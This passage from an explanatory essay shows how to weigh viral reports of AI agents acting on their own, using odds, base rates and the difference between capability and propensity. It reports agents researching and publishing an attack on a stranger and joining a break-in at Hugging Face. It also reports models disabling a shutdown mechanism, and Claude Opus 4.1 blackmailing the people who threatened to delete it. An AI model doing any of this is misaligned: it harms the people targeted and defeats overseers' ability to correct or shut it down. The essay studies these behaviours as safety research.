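| Also with a clean log, independent of the history | 40 | 10 | 4 to 1 |
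| Also with a clean log, if half of those who forged the history forged the log too | 40 | 50 | 4 to 5 |
| Also with a clean log, if 80% of them did | 40 | 80 | 1 to 2 |

In the last row, the clean log does not change the odds that the act was genuine, because clean logs are as common among the remaining staged cases as among the genuine ones. Multiplying the odds by eight anyway would give an 80% chance that the act was genuine, when the correct figure is 33%.

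In real cases, it is easy to count evidence from one source more than once. MJ Rathbun's operator supplied the denial, the explanation of the persona file and the quoted messages, so these shouldn't count as three separate confirmations. Twenty news articles about one screenshot add almost no evidence beyond the screenshot itself. The Hugging Face evidence is stronger partly because the victim had recorded the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible.

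### Believing all eleven cases, or none

Only one of the eleven viral cases in the invented month is genuine, so a person who dismisses them all is right about 91% of them. Blanket dismissal therefore looks like excellent judgement when it is judged only on famous cases.

Dismissing all eleven cases looks much worse as an estimate of what agents do. The dismisser concludes that agents committed no dramatic acts on their own, but they committed 20, of which one was among the eleven cases and 19 never went viral. The believer's total of eleven is closer to 20, but only because the ten false cases it includes partly offset the 19 real ones it misses.

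The believer also gets a distorted idea of the risk. Ten of the eleven examples show what people thought would frighten or amuse an audience. Somebody who learned about agents from Moltbook's most famous screenshots would worry about secret languages and robot uprisings. The e-mail to Pike and the Hugging Face break-in suggest a less theatrical risk, that agents will pursue an assigned goal by means nobody approved.

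Both people would also misread a trend. If staging doubled the next month while genuine acts stayed at 20, viral cases would rise from 11 to 21, and the believer would think the danger had nearly doubled. If genuine acts doubled to 40 while staging stayed the same, viral cases would rise from 11 to 12. The believer would think the danger had risen by 9%, and the dismisser would see no danger in either month.

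Investigating all eleven cases would help, but it would give only a rough estimate of the number of genuine acts. Finding one genuine case and dividing by the 5% that go viral gives the right answer, 20, but finding exactly one would be consistent with anything from almost no genuine acts to about 110. A random sample of agents' logs would give a better estimate, because it would include acts that nobody had shared.

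The two errors can also make each other more likely. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that sensational stories about AI make later true cases less credible. If ten of eleven cases were false alarms, it is reasonable to start with odds of 1 to 10 that the next one is real, but it is a mistake to keep those odds after good evidence arrives. Dismissing a case can also mean losing the evidence, because nobody asks a company to preserve the log of a case that everyone assumes is fake.

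### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A staged episode can still teach something about the model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the usual distinction between capability, what a system can do, and propensity, what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested six families of models and predicted their behaviour better by measuring both than by measuring either alone.

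If MJ Rathbun's operator did order the attack, the episode would still show that the model can research a stranger, write a damaging post and publish it, and that it did so without refusing. But it would be little evidence that the model attacks people when nobody asks it to, since an obedient model with no such tendency would have produced the same post. A post that a person typed by hand doesn't even show what the model can do. Learning that an episode was staged is therefore reassuring about an agent's tendencies only because it removes one piece of evidence for them.

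A genuine act shows that an agent will sometimes do such a thing, but measuring how often requires counting the occasions when it could have. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, or 58%, joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR also reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those experiments. If there were 20,000, 3.5% took part. The 58% is the share of agents that had already found the board and could see others attacking, while the 3.5% is the share of all agents that started the test, many of which had a task they could solve or had stopped before the attack began.

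Neither figure predicts what the same models would do as office assistants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines propensity relative to an agent's deployment conditions and warns that measurements can become outdated as those conditions change. OpenAI's later tests with ChatGPT's software and instructions showed how much the conditions can matter.

Small changes to the wording of a prompt can also affect how a model behaves. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found more innocent explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but they stopped doing so once researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 was threatened with deletion and blackmailed the people responsible in 86% of runs. The rate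 fell to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

Nobody had asked for blackmail in either version, so the model chose it in both. But by the counterfactual test, the line accounted for 68 of the 86 percentage points. The remaining 18% is better evidence of what the model tends to do in that scenario, though people had still designed the scenario around a threat to delete it.
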